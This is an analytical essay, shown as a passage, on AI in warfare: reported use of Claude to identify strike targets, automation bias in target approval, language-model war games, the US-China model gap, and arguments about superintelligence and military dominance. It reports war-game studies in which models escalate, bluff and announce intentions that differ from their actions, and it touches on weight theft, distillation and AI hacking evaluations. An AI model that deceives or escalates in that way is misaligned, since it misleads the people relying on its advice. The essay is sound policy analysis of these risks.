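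The most repeated number, 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, has been used for both targets struck and targets identified with AI. Central Command claimed to have struck more than 1,000 targets in that period, according to Homeland Security News Wire. The Post later reported, according to Segye Ilbo, that American forces used Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, to identify about 1,000 targets in the same period. Armed forces prepare target files for years before a war, so many of the places hit on the first day must have been on American lists long before Claude was released. "Identify" could mean that the model discovered a target, or only that it found the right file and moved it up the list.

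People have also blamed AI for an American strike that hit an elementary school beside a Revolutionary Guard naval base in the city of Minab and killed an estimated 120 children. The Pentagon opened an investigation, and members of Congress asked whether AI had helped to pick the target. In March the New York Times reported that a preliminary inquiry pointed to outdated intelligence that showed the building as still part of the base.

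Nobody has published evidence that Claude or any other model chose the school. A model may have passed on the old entry without flagging the problem, or ranked the target highly, but the same mistake could have come from people and ordinary databases without one. The Pentagon has not released the history of the target's file or the logs of what users asked the model, which would probably settle the question.

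### Why approval may be a weak check

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too readily on a machine's output, either by following it despite contrary evidence or by missing a problem because the machine raised no alarm. Psychologists studied it in cockpits long before language models existed.

In a 1999 experiment, Linda Skitka and colleagues had students watch gauges in a simple flight simulator. The gauges were always correct, and the experimenters told the students so. Some students also had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to flag an event, its users noticed the event only 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students with no aid. When the aid gave an instruction that contradicted the gauges, its users followed it about two-thirds of the time. Experienced airline pilots made both kinds of mistake in related studies.

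A newer experiment more closely resembles targeting. In 2024 Colin Holbrook and colleagues showed more than 500 people a quick series of images in a simulated drone mission. Participants had to remember which images showed enemies and decide whether to fire. A robot or on-screen AI then agreed or disagreed with them at random. When it disagreed, most people changed their minds, and their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%, no better than guessing.

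These participants were students and internet volunteers, and a trained officer might do better. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested how knowledge of AI affects trust in its advice. In their study, 9,000 adults in nine countries had to identify aircraft with advice from either a person or an AI. Those who knew least about AI tended to distrust it. People with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among those who knew more. If soldiers behave in the same way, a short introductory course on AI could make them worse at checking it. But this study also tested ordinary adults. Experiments on serving officers using a modern targeting system would be better evidence, but few have been published.

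During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy jet, killing three airmen. The Patriot system had misclassified the Tornado as a missile, and the battery's crew had very little time to question the classification. A Pentagon review later found that the Army had trained Patriot operators to trust the software.

Several features of a busy headquarters make the bias worse. The person approving a target usually reads the machine's own summary of the evidence it used. Officers have little reason to check the next answer from a model that has been right a hundred times in a row, and if they hold up an attack they will have to explain the delay to a superior. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 reported that Israeli officers in Gaza had spent about 20 seconds on each person marked by a system called Lavender, often just to confirm that the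 target was male. The Israeli military denied that the system picked targets and said that analysts examined each one independently. Lavender was not a language model, but a short review is just as weak when a language model makes the list.

The Pentagon's April doctrine calls for caution about "over-reliance on AI output without human oversight", NDTV reports, and makes commanders responsible for obeying the law whatever tool they use. But it does not include the ethical guidelines it describes as necessary, and Bloomberg's account of it mentions no minimum time for reviewing a target.

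One practical remedy is for officers to record their own judgement before seeing the machine's recommendation. Another is for the software to display the strongest evidence against a target next to the evidence for it. Supervisors can also insert false targets into an exercise and count how many are approved, much as airport X-ray machines show security staff fake images of guns.

It is less clear whether anyone in the Pentagon will check that such measures work. GAO surveyed officials from 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, including tools that identify targets, and published the results on 14 October. Six officials said their teams had identified risks in operational use. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their product in service. The Pentagon's 2021 principles encourage such monitoring, but the office that teaches them had filled only three of its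 ten posts, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Ten projects are too few to represent the whole department, and some were at an early stage.

### The case that models prevent mistakes

People also kill civilians by mistake without AI. In 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. Members of the crew thought the aircraft was descending towards them, but the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly recorded it as climbing. A program that alerted the crew to the contradiction might have saved the plane. Fear and fatigue do not affect computers, which can also compare every new report with thousands of old ones.

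If the reports about outdated intelligence are right, Minab may be a case for using more AI. Several targeting experts told Bloomberg that automated checks against public sources such as Google Maps could flag anomalies for a person to review. Such a check could plausibly have shown that the building was a school. The task would suit a language model because it involves searching messy public information and explaining doubts in plain words. The April doctrine describes a similar use, in which AI compares data from several sensors to confirm a report.

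This argument seems right as far as it goes, but there is very little evidence on whether the tools have reduced civilian harm. The Pentagon has published no comparison of target files prepared with and without a language model, and nobody outside the Pentagon can make one. The June memorandum claims that AI enables operations that "minimize harm to civilians" but gives no figures.

Speed can also cancel out an improvement in accuracy. If the officer who went from approving 30 targets an hour to 80 also cut his error rate from 2% to 1%, his mistakes in ten hours would rise from six in 300 targets to eight in 800. These error rates are invented, and a commander might not want 800 targets. But a tool that makes each attack more careful can still lead to more civilian deaths if it also makes attacks much easier to order. That depends on how many targets commanders and politicians decide to attack.

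A cautious military would first use a model to raise doubts about targets, and would require much stronger proof of reliability before using it to raise confidence in them. A mistaken doubt wastes ten minutes of an analyst's time, but mistaken confidence may lead to deaths. Public accounts of AI use in the Iran war, however, mostly describe finding and ranking targets.

### War games played by language models

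A model can also advise on escalation, meaning whether to answer an enemy's move with a stronger one. The Journal's report that Central Command used Claude to simulate battle scenarios suggests that such advice is no longer hypothetical. Researchers cannot observe those simulations, so they have built their own.

Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues ran the first prominent set of war games with language models in 2024. Eight copies of one model each played an invented country for 14 turns, choosing actions that ranged from negotiation to nuclear attack. The team ran each of five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, ten times in each of three scenarios. All five tended to escalate, often suddenly, and countries built up arms even when the game began peacefully. Nuclear attacks were rare and came mostly from a version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training. Developers replaced all these models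 long ago, so the results are historical.

Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with 214 national security experts. The experts played in teams through a fictional crisis between the United States and China over Taiwan, and OpenAI models then simulated the same teams. The models and the experts broadly agreed on many decisions, but the models could be more aggressive. Telling the models to play characters such as pacifists or violent sociopaths made no significant difference to their choices. This should worry a planner who asks a model how a particular foreign leader would respond, though newer models may be better at playing characters.

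Kenneth Payne, a strategist at King's College London, published the best-known recent study in February 2026. He had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers, two at a time. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The actions ranged from complete surrender, through diplomacy and conventional war, to an all-out nuclear exchange. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

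In 20 of the 21 games, at least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon, meaning a smaller one for use against military targets. All-out nuclear war was rare. No model chose any of the eight options for conceding or surrendering, even when losing badly, although models sometimes reduced the violence for a while. Deadlines greatly changed how GPT-5.2 played against its rivals. It was restrained in games without a time limit and lost all of them, but in games with a deadline it escalated sharply as the deadline approached and won three-quarters of them.

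The models also bluffed, tracked whether their opponents' announcements were honest, and wrote at length about credibility and deterrence. Payne therefore thinks such simulations can be useful for studying strategy, provided people learn how models differ from human leaders.

The 95% figure comes from a small sample of 21 games, and Payne had no human players for comparison. He also built accidents into the game, and in 18 of the 21 games an action went further than its player had chosen. Losing a city had no real consequences for the models, and they may well have treated the crisis as a game. A different scenario or scoring rule could produce a very different rate.

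The most important limit of Payne's games is that the models were in command and nobody could overrule them. No government is known to plan to give a model that authority, and in November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Payne's results are better evidence of what a model might suggest to a president or a general. If the model never suggests a concession, and the leader shows the same automation bias as Skitka's students, the leader may give concessions too little attention.

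Some of a model's tendency to escalate is fairly easy to change. In 2025 Sebastian Elbaum and Jonathan Panter repeated a war game from an earlier study with two simple interventions that needed no technical work on the model, and escalation fell substantially. They concluded that calls to restrict language models in national security were premature. Their result also means that a model's tendency to escalate depends partly on its setup, and that a careless or hawkish setup could probably increase it again. A commander who reads the model's advice during a crisis may never see the instructions behind it.

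## What it means for a state to lead in AI

The usual reason American officials give for wanting these tools quickly is that the country has to stay ahead of China. A state can be ahead in AI in at least four ways: it can have the best model, the most computing power, the widest adoption, or the armed forces that use AI best. Rival states can each hold some of these leads at the same time, although politicians tend to speak of a single race.

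### Four kinds of lead

The United States has the best models. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines results from many tests into a single score called the Epoch Capabilities Index. Every model that topped the index between 2023 and the end of 2025 was American.

The American lead in computing power is larger. US firms control roughly 70% of the world's AI computing power and Chinese firms around 10%, according to *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026), a Foreign Affairs essay reprinted by QOSHE. Computing power is needed to train new models, and it also limits how many copies of an existing model can run at once. A state with a slightly worse model and seven times the computing power could therefore get more work done than its rival.

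China does better on adoption, at least by some counts. Chan (2026) told a House committee in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* that Chinese models now have more downloads than American ones on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. Airbnb's customer service agent relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen. China also accounted for 54% of the world's industrial robot installations in 2024, according to CIW's *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S. on investment*. Many of those robots probably use little AI, but they give China more machines to add it to. American companies still earn far more from their models, so they lead among paying customers.

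Military use is the hardest to compare. American forces have used a frontier model in a major war, while the public evidence on China mostly concerns what its army has tried to buy. A country can also make good military use of AI without having the best technology. Ukraine has no frontier developer, yet many of its drones partly steer themselves. Similarly, some French tanks in 1940 had thicker armour and bigger guns than the German ones, but Germany used its tanks more effectively by massing them and fitting them with radios.

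A country's best model may not be available to its own military. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was the highest-scoring public model on a widely used index in November 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. The Pentagon had spent much of that year removing Anthropic's products.

### How far behind China's models are

Most forecasts about superintelligence concern the lead in models, which Epoch measures in time. For each day, it takes the best Chinese score and calculates how long ago the best American model last scored about the same or lower. For example, Kimi K2.6, which the Beijing company Moonshot released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had exceeded that score on 18 November 2025, so Kimi was about five months behind. Between 2023 and 2025, China's lag averaged seven months and ranged from four to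 14 months.

Epoch AI compared open-weight models with closed ones for January to May 2026. This is nearly a comparison of Chinese and American models, because almost all the leading Chinese models were open-weight and the leading American ones were closed. The open models lagged by an average of four months under a lenient test, which counts an open model as having caught up if an older closed model is not significantly better. When Epoch required the open model to have the higher score, the lag was six months. The average gap was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

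Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests models on hacking. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber* found that the best open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the frontier, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Zhipu (Z.ai), was four months behind on 70 short tasks that each test a particular skill, and nearly seven months behind on an attack on a simulated company network that would take an expert about 20 hours. AISI warned that these results can't be applied to other abilities, and that open models might not match the big jumps that two American models had made in April.

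A later test suggests that the warning was justified. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July and claimed that it was comparable to the best American models, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*. When AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), then tested it on exploiting software flaws, it scored 32.2%, while the top American models averaged 76.2%, according to ThreatCluster's *Kimi K3 Cyber Capabilities Assessed*, a second-hand summary.

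By contrast, Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2026) reported that the best American model led the best Chinese one by just 2.7% in March and that the gap had "effectively closed". The figure comes from Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. Arena turns the votes into ratings like those of chess players. CIW gives the two models' ratings as 1,503 and 1,464.

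The percentage gap between two Arena ratings means very little, because the scale has no natural zero. If Arena added 1,000 points to every rating, the models would be as good as before, but the gap would shrink to 1.6%. The meaningful figure is the difference of 39 points, which implies that people prefer the American model's answer about 56% of the time, a modest lead. But voters mostly judge ordinary conversations, where many models are already good enough, so they would not notice if one model were much better at breaking into a network.

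The choice of test also explains why estimates of the lag in months disagree. In the spring of 2026, three estimates appeared for one model, DeepSeek V4 Pro. The company's own test results implied that the model was about two months behind. Its technical paper put the lag at three to six months, as CFR noted, and CAISI (2026) put it at about eight.

CAISI's detailed results show how this can happen. On one set of competition mathematics problems, DeepSeek scored 97% and GPT-5.5 scored 100%. On a programming test that CAISI kept private, DeepSeek scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. When both models are close to full marks, a test can't show much difference between them. Developers can also tune a model for public tests, deliberately or not. CAISI committed to its full set of tests before seeing the results, so it did not pick only the ones DeepSeek did badly on.

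The gap between American and Chinese models also depends on when it is measured. A Chinese release closes it for a few weeks, and the next American releases open it again. Kimi K3 ranked third in the world in July on the index from Artificial Analysis, a testing company, but had fallen to ninth by mid-September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026).

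In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the state newspaper China Daily, put the gap between the two countries at around 3%, the lowest on record. By November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis index, while the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47. Artificial Analysis had recently added tests on which Chinese models do worse, but that probably explains only part of the difference. Tom's Hardware cites an Epoch estimate that GLM-5.3 is six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5, and suggests the lag could grow to nine months.

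A lag of six to nine months therefore seems the most reasonable estimate for general capability in late 2026, and the lag in hacking may be longer. All these figures compare released models, and American developers sometimes hold back their best model for a while, so the true gap could be wider.

### What a lag in months is worth

Amodei has argued that democracies can slow AI development only by as much as they lead, because otherwise China would pull ahead. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, asked people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough, and nobody seemed to have a clear answer. The question is hard partly because how much better the leader's models are depends on how fast models are improving as well as on the lag in months.

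Suppose that capability doubles every *d* months and the follower takes the same path *L* months later. The leader is then *L*/*d* doublings ahead, so its capability is 2^(*L*/*d*) times the follower's. With a lag of four months and a doubling time of four months, the ratio is 2^(4/4), or 2. If capability doubles every month, the same lag gives a ratio of 2^(4/1), or 16.

| Doubling time | Ratio with a 4-month lag | Ratio with a 7-month lag |
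|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 1.5 | 2 |
| 4 months | 2 | 3.4 |
| 2 months | 4 | 11 |
| 1 month | 16 | 128 |

"Capability" here has to be measured on a scale where doubling is meaningful. The usual choice is METR's measure of task length, which is the time a skilled person would need for the longest tasks that a model completes about half the time. In 2025 METR reported that this length had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. Epoch's index is unsuitable because a model that scores 160 isn't twice as good as one that scores 80.

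Suppose the leader's best model can handle a task that takes a person 16 hours, or two working days, and the follower is four months behind. If the length of the tasks models can handle doubles every four months, the follower's model can handle an eight-hour task, but if it doubles every month, the follower's model can handle only a one-hour task. The leader could then give its model whole projects that the follower would still have to break into pieces.

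A 16-fold lead in task length does not mean a 16-fold lead in military or economic power. The formula also assumes the lag stays at four months when progress speeds up, but the lag could change. If the leader speeds up and the follower does the same four months later, the ratio climbs from 2 to 16 over those four months and then stays there. The ratio keeps growing if the follower never speeds up, and the lag shrinks if the follower gets better at copying.

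### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

The doubling time could fall sharply if AI did much of the work of building the next AI. The best evidence that this has begun is a 1.9-fold speed-up in the growth of test scores, which METR attributed mostly to AI. If growth in task length sped up by the same factor, a seven-month doubling time would fall to 3.7 months. A four-month lag would then give a ratio of 2.1 instead of 1.5, though METR's margin of error allows for a ratio anywhere from 1.8 to 3.

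That would be a useful gain for the leader, but it is far short of 16. For capability to double every month, progress would have to be about seven times as fast as before. OpenAI's internal data and Naam's analysis of real work there both show slower progress, which is evidence against a change on that scale so far.

The gap between American and Chinese models is another rough check on whether AI is speeding up research. If it had been doing so mainly in American companies, Chinese models should have fallen further behind in 2026. By Epoch's figures, the average lag for open-weight models did rise, from three months in the period to October 2025 to four months in early 2026. After DeepSeek V4's release, CFR suggested that the gap might be widening because US firms use AI to develop their next models. But AISI found that the lag in hacking had shrunk by June, and the clearer widening in the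 autumn has other possible causes, including tighter limits on chips. The gap is therefore weak evidence both for and against an American speedup.

Computing power may limit how much AI speeds up AI research. An AI system can propose a hundred experiments in an afternoon, but each one needs chips, and a large training run takes weeks however quickly someone wrote the code. This would slow everyone down, but China more because it has fewer chips. Chinese companies can also use AI in their own research, but their models would become good enough to help a few months after the American ones, so the feedback loop would start later in China. That delay could put China at a large disadvantage if progress keeps accelerating, but China could catch up to much the same level if a shortage of chips soon slows progress.

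### How a lead is lost

Theft of a model's weights would be the quickest way to lose a lead, because the thief would get the whole model at once and the lag for that model would drop to zero. In 2024 researchers at RAND, an American research institute, listed 38 ways to steal weights, including hacking and bribing staff. Each extra copy of the weights, such as one on a military network, also has to be protected. The thief would still need enough chips to run the model widely, and would not automatically get the skills to build the next one. The thief could be China, but it could also be the United States, which CNAS says should prepare to steal or reverse engineer AGI technology if China gets it first.

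In distillation, a company sends a stronger model a very large number of questions, saves the answers and any visible reasoning, and trains its own model to produce similar text. The company needs only an account with the stronger model's developer, or thousands of accounts if the developer is trying to stop it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all described large distillation campaigns, and Anthropic attributed some to DeepSeek and other Chinese companies. On 8 September 2026, the FBI and two other US agencies accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious and targeted" distillation, The Korea Times reports. Several leading Chinese companies deny that their progress depends on distillation.

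Chan thinks the campaigns are serious but don't fully explain China's progress, because distillation improves a model only up to a point and Chinese researchers have made advances of their own. Distillation seems better suited to following a leader than to overtaking one, since it needs a stronger model to learn from. Developers can also make distillation harder. Anthropic strengthened its defences in October, and companies now hide much of a model's reasoning. DeepSeek is reportedly struggling with this. A developer could stop distillation altogether by not selling its best model, but it would lose the revenue.

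Published research gives away methods but not finished models. In 2017, Google researchers published the design behind nearly all of today's language models, and anyone could use it. American companies have since become more secretive, while Chinese ones publish detailed technical reports. When DeepSeek found a way for models to process long texts with less computation, Z.ai adopted it, and American companies can read the same papers. Publishing probably helps the follower more than the leader, but the United States no longer supplies all the ideas.

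Researchers can also take what they know to another country. Some, including Moonshot's chief executive, have left the United States to run Chinese labs. But of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025, according to research that Qian cites. Chinese labs pay roughly an eighth as much as American ones and have fewer chips for experiments.

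### Chips and the H200 decision

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200, then its second most powerful AI chip, to approved Chinese customers. Supporters expected the sales to earn money for American companies and keep Chinese developers using American technology without endangering the American lead in models. QOSHE warns that the sales could help Chinese companies spread cheaper AI around the world and build it into machines and factories. The United States might then lose ground in adoption even if it kept the best model.

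A country can also use chips it doesn't own. Chinese companies have rented American chips in data centres elsewhere in Asia. The US government tightened its rules on such rentals in 2026, and Tom's Hardware reports that Zhipu then delayed releases because it had less access to advanced chips. Meanwhile, some of those data centres had more capacity than they could rent out. This suggests that the rules were working, but at some cost to countries friendly to the US.

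China is trying to make its own chips, which supplied nearly 41% of the Chinese market in 2025 but are still much weaker than Nvidia's. Huawei's forthcoming Ascend 950DT can do 2 quadrillion low-precision calculations a second, while Nvidia's Rubin can do 50 quadrillion. Huawei compensates by linking hundreds of chips together, which uses more electricity. China has plenty of electricity, and added more than 540 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2025. But Qian points out that electricity can't replace missing chips. China's factories struggle to make advanced chips in large numbers without the best Dutch lithography machines, which China is not allowed to buy.

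Chan believes that export controls have slowed Chinese AI in the short run but pushed China to build its own chip industry, and that they may help that industry in the long run. The delay could matter enormously if superintelligence is two years away, but if it is fifteen years away, the United States may have gained only a temporary advantage while making its rival more independent.

### Whether Beijing is racing for AGI

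Chan says Chinese policymakers are not aiming for AGI. They want to use AI to improve manufacturing, health care, research and government services, and their "AI Plus" programme promotes its use in all these areas. Robots are another priority. AI in physical machines is a main target of a new $138 billion state venture capital fund, and the Chinese company Unitree said it made more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Chinese developers have focused on models that are cheap to run and free to download.

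Spending fits this account. Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years. The four largest American cloud and internet companies planned to spend about $650 billion in 2026 alone, according to Chan's April testimony. If China were determined to reach AGI first, it would probably spend more and perhaps put its scarce chips into one national project.

But China's focus may also reflect its constraints. Chan himself attributes it partly to shortages of chips and capital. A government that can't win a race on computing power has good reasons to choose a different race, and it might join the first one if it got more chips. Some Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, already say they want AGI. CNAS examined China's approach in four ways and concluded that it is a messy mixture. AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing, but it is not the "North Star" that it is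 in Silicon Valley and may never be.

CNAS's description seems closest to the evidence, and it allows for a change of course. The chip programme, which Chan compares to the Manhattan Project, is poor evidence for either view, because China would need the chips for AGI but also for millions of factory robots and hospital systems. Decisions about open-weight models may be more revealing, because a government that wanted to protect a lead would probably stop companies from giving their best models away. Moonshot still published the weights of China's highest-scoring model in November. Alibaba kept its newest model, Qwen 4, on its own servers, but perhaps only because it wanted to charge for it.

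## Whether a lead in superintelligence would bring military dominance

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a decisive strategic advantage as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. He was thinking mostly of a single research project or its AI, but writers on national security have since applied the idea to states.

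A decisive strategic advantage is much stronger than an ordinary military edge. American submarines have been quieter than Chinese ones for decades, and China would lose many ships in a war at sea because of this. But it hasn't stopped China from claiming Taiwan, building missiles or doing much else that the United States dislikes. A state with a decisive strategic advantage could stop all of it, however China resisted.

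How much superiority a state needs for military dominance depends on what everyone else has. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that a technology that would have let its owner conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Domination may also be much harder than destruction, because the dominant state might have to be safe from every present and future attack. A state that can wreck its rival's economy but can't prevent retaliation does not dominate that rival.

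### The argument in four premises

The case for dominance runs roughly as follows:

1. A lead in AI becomes very large, because superintelligence speeds up research, including research on AI.
2. The leader turns the lead into usable military capability before its rivals catch up.
3. That capability overcomes the rivals' defences.
4. The leader keeps control of its AI and is willing to use the advantage.

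All four steps have to hold, though they are not independent. A longer lead gives more time for the second step and makes the third easier.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the fullest argument that a lead in superintelligence would bring military dominance in "The Free World Must Prevail", a chapter of his 2024 *Situational Awareness*. He expects billions of automated scientists, each smarter than the best human, to make a century of military progress in less than a decade. Robot factories would then produce millions of missile interceptors and billions of drones. "It would simply be no contest", he writes. Lawfare noted that he was raising millions of dollars at the time for an investment fund based on this thesis.

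In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) briefly makes the same argument about a Chinese lead. If Chinese projects avoided losing control of their AI, he writes, they could "militarily dominate democracies", for example with AI-driven drones. He was agreeing with the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. According to The Straits Times' *US’ Bessent warns ‘nothing would matter’ if China wins the AI race*, Bessent had said that "nothing else would matter" if China pulled away on AI, and that even America's large defence budget would not protect it.

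Stefan Bauschard, who writes about AI and education, thinks this argument leaves out most of the steps. In *The Race to What?* (2026), he agrees that democracies need competitive AI, but he wants to know what a lead would let one side do to the other, which a higher place on a leaderboard doesn't show.

### How much military progress a lead is worth

Aschenbrenner's main example is the Gulf War of 1991, in which he thinks the American-led coalition had a technological lead of 20 to 30 years. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours. By his figures, the coalition had 292 dead and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq had at least 20,000 dead and lost more than 3,000 tanks. He thinks that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive.

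His arithmetic works for the longer leads. A century of progress in under a decade is at least ten years of progress per calendar year, so a lead of two or three years would equal the 20 or 30 years that the coalition had. But American models are only about six to nine months ahead of Chinese ones. At that rate, their lead would equal five to eight years of military progress, and most armies already use much equipment older than that. For a seven-month lead to equal 20 years, military technology would have to advance about 34 times as fast as normal.

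Aschenbrenner argues that even a lead of a few months could matter if AI improves itself very quickly, because it could separate roughly human-level systems from substantially superhuman ones. He thinks the first superintelligences might then be enough for military dominance before anyone had deployed them widely, because they could shut down a rival's armed forces by hacking. He admits that nobody knows the limits of science or how much friction will slow things down. This version of the argument requires a runaway loop of AI improving AI, which nobody has yet demonstrated. It also depends heavily on software, because a few months is too short to build much hardware.

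The Gulf War is also a less straightforward example than Aschenbrenner suggests. In 1996 the political scientist Stephen Biddle argued that coalition technology was so lethal partly because the Iraqis made serious mistakes. Republican Guard crews parked on the surface behind piles of loose sand, which did not stop a tank round and showed the Americans where to aim. They also failed to post proper lookouts. Biddle thought a more skilful army with equally old tanks would have done much better. If he is right, a lead in technology is worth more against a badly trained opponent than against one that knows how to hide and spread out.

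The coalition's equipment had also taken years to field. The US Army began receiving Abrams tanks in 1980, and the Air Force had flown stealth aircraft for most of the 1980s. By 1991, crews had trained on both for years.

### Turning a discovery into power

Whether a lead in superintelligence would bring military dominance depends partly on cost. CNAS notes that AGI would have to do specific valuable tasks at a price competitive with other methods. Even a perfect missile interceptor designed by AI would be nearly useless against thousands of $30,000 drones if each interceptor cost $4 million.

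CNAS proposes five ways AGI could shift the balance between the United States and China. The first is faster economic growth and more productive capacity. This could pay for everything else, but it takes time. Aschenbrenner thinks growth of tens of percent a year is plausible, but an economy growing at 30% a year would be only about 17% larger after seven months.

The second is influence over the world's information. If people in Jakarta and Nairobi get their news and advice from one country's models, that country might be able to shape what they believe about a war. This is closer to soft power, but it could affect which countries offer bases or join a blockade.

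The third, new military capabilities, is the only directly military one. The fourth is large-scale misalignment or loss of control, in which AI pursues aims that its owners did not intend. The fifth is a set of later political effects. For instance, mass unemployment could turn voters against their government in the middle of a crisis, and CNAS wants programmes to cushion society for reasons like this. The last two could easily leave the state that gets AGI first weaker than it was before.

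Discoveries also spread, which is the main concern of Foreign Affairs' *How AI Innovation Becomes Geopolitical Power* (2026). Jim Mitre, named as its author by RealClearPolitics (2026), expects companies and universities to make most AI-driven discoveries using commercial models, and rivals to learn of them quickly, leaving Washington little time to benefit. He says Washington needs a "conversion machine", meaning institutions that can anticipate breakthroughs, judge which ones matter, and develop and deploy new capabilities before rivals do.

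In one of his examples, two cybersecurity firms used AI to find flaws in PHP, software that runs an estimated 70% of the world's websites. If the US government learned of such a flaw first, it could keep the flaw secret and use it against China, or have it repaired. Because PHP is free and public, a repair would protect Chinese websites as well as American ones. Officials would have to understand the flaw and make this difficult choice within days, before another team found it.

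A few months' lead in the technology may matter less than what the Lebanese Army's essay *The Real Competition* calls "conversion capacity", the ability to get from invention to production and deployment at scale, repeatedly and under stress. The American lead over China is roughly half a year, and the Pentagon took about that long to replace one company's language models with other companies' on its classified networks, even though it could buy the replacements off the shelf.

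The best reply is that a superintelligence could itself do much of the work of turning a technical lead into military power. It could design the weapon, plan the factory, write the training manual and fill in the procurement forms. This would save a lot of time, because paperwork and bad planning cause much of the delay in military programmes. But officials would still have to trust a plan they couldn't fully check, and legislators would have to fund it. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a later review of his forecasts, found them more convincing on computing and energy than on political coalitions. For example, looser export controls and commercial deals did not fit the security response he had expected from Washington.

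RAND's *Maintaining Freedom of Action* (2026) compares seven broad strategies for superintelligence, including acceleration, deterrence and a moratorium, and finds that each depends on unresolved assumptions. It therefore recommends that the United States avoid committing itself too early or too late. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, reports that the plan includes overhauling the country's security institutions so they can use new AI capabilities. This overhaul would be worth doing even if the strong claim about dominance is wrong.

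### Inventors and users of earlier weapons

In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), Michael Horowitz argued that whether armed forces adopt a new way of fighting depends mainly on how much each unit costs and how far they must reorganise to use it. Expensive innovations that disrupt careers and routines spread more slowly than cheap ones that need little reorganisation, and can give a large advantage to the few states that manage the change.

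Aircraft carriers are one of his main cases. Britain completed the first carrier with a full-length flight deck, HMS Argus, in 1918. For most of the next two decades the Royal Air Force controlled the navy's aircraft, and many admirals saw planes mainly as scouts for battleships. British airmen went to Japan in 1921 to train its naval pilots. Japan and the United States learned to group carriers together and use them as the main striking force, and in December 1941 Japan sent six against Pearl Harbor. In April 1942 Japanese carrier aircraft sank HMS Hermes, the first ship designed from the start as an aircraft carrier.

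Britain had the invention, the money and the world's most experienced navy. It lost the lead because other countries, including one it had helped to teach, organised themselves better around the new weapon.

Jeffrey Ding makes a similar argument about whole economies in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He distinguishes leading in one new industry from spreading a general-purpose technology through many ordinary ones. Before the First World War, Germany led in chemistry and made most of the world's synthetic dyes. In Ding's account, the United States still overtook the other industrial powers because it spread machine tools and standardised production across many industries. It trained large numbers of ordinary mechanical engineers to put these methods to use, a job that a few brilliant laboratories could not have done.

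If AI follows this pattern, the state that spreads it most widely should gain more than the state with the best model. *America's AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War*, an opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, takes this view and describes China as probably ahead. It argues that no single AI threshold gives a decisive advantage, let alone a permanent one, and that China's cheap models and many factory robots give it a strong base for adoption.

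A Foreign Affairs article summarised by Minval Politika, an Azerbaijani outlet, reaches the opposite conclusion about who is ahead. American companies use cloud computing more than twice as much as Chinese ones, and the US market for business software is about ten times as large. When small Chinese hospitals tried to use DeepSeek, they had no systems to collect the data it needed. The two articles cover different parts of the economy. China may well be better placed to use AI in factories, and the United States in offices, research and software.

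Horowitz and Ding describe changes that took decades, so their evidence counts against dominance only if superintelligence spreads about as gradually. A weapon that was effective as soon as it was deployed would leave rivals no time to reorganise. A rival that stole the model would still need the hardware and people to run it, and according to Kritik Bakis' *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, these are much harder to reproduce than the model.

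### Hacking as the fastest route

Cyber operations are the military use of superintelligence that comes closest to working immediately. A model can produce an attack without a factory, and copying the attack costs almost nothing. The model can also check whether an attack worked, because it either gets into the computer or it doesn't, and Mitre notes that AI does best where a machine can check the answer. If a short lead in AI can't bring a large advantage in cyber operations, it is unlikely to bring one in other kinds of military operation.

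The most useful test is "The Last Ones", in which Britain's AISI simulates an attack on a company network. A human expert would need about 20 hours to complete its 32 steps, from searching the network to taking full control of it. Along the way, the attacker has to steal passwords, move from one machine to the next and use what it finds on each.

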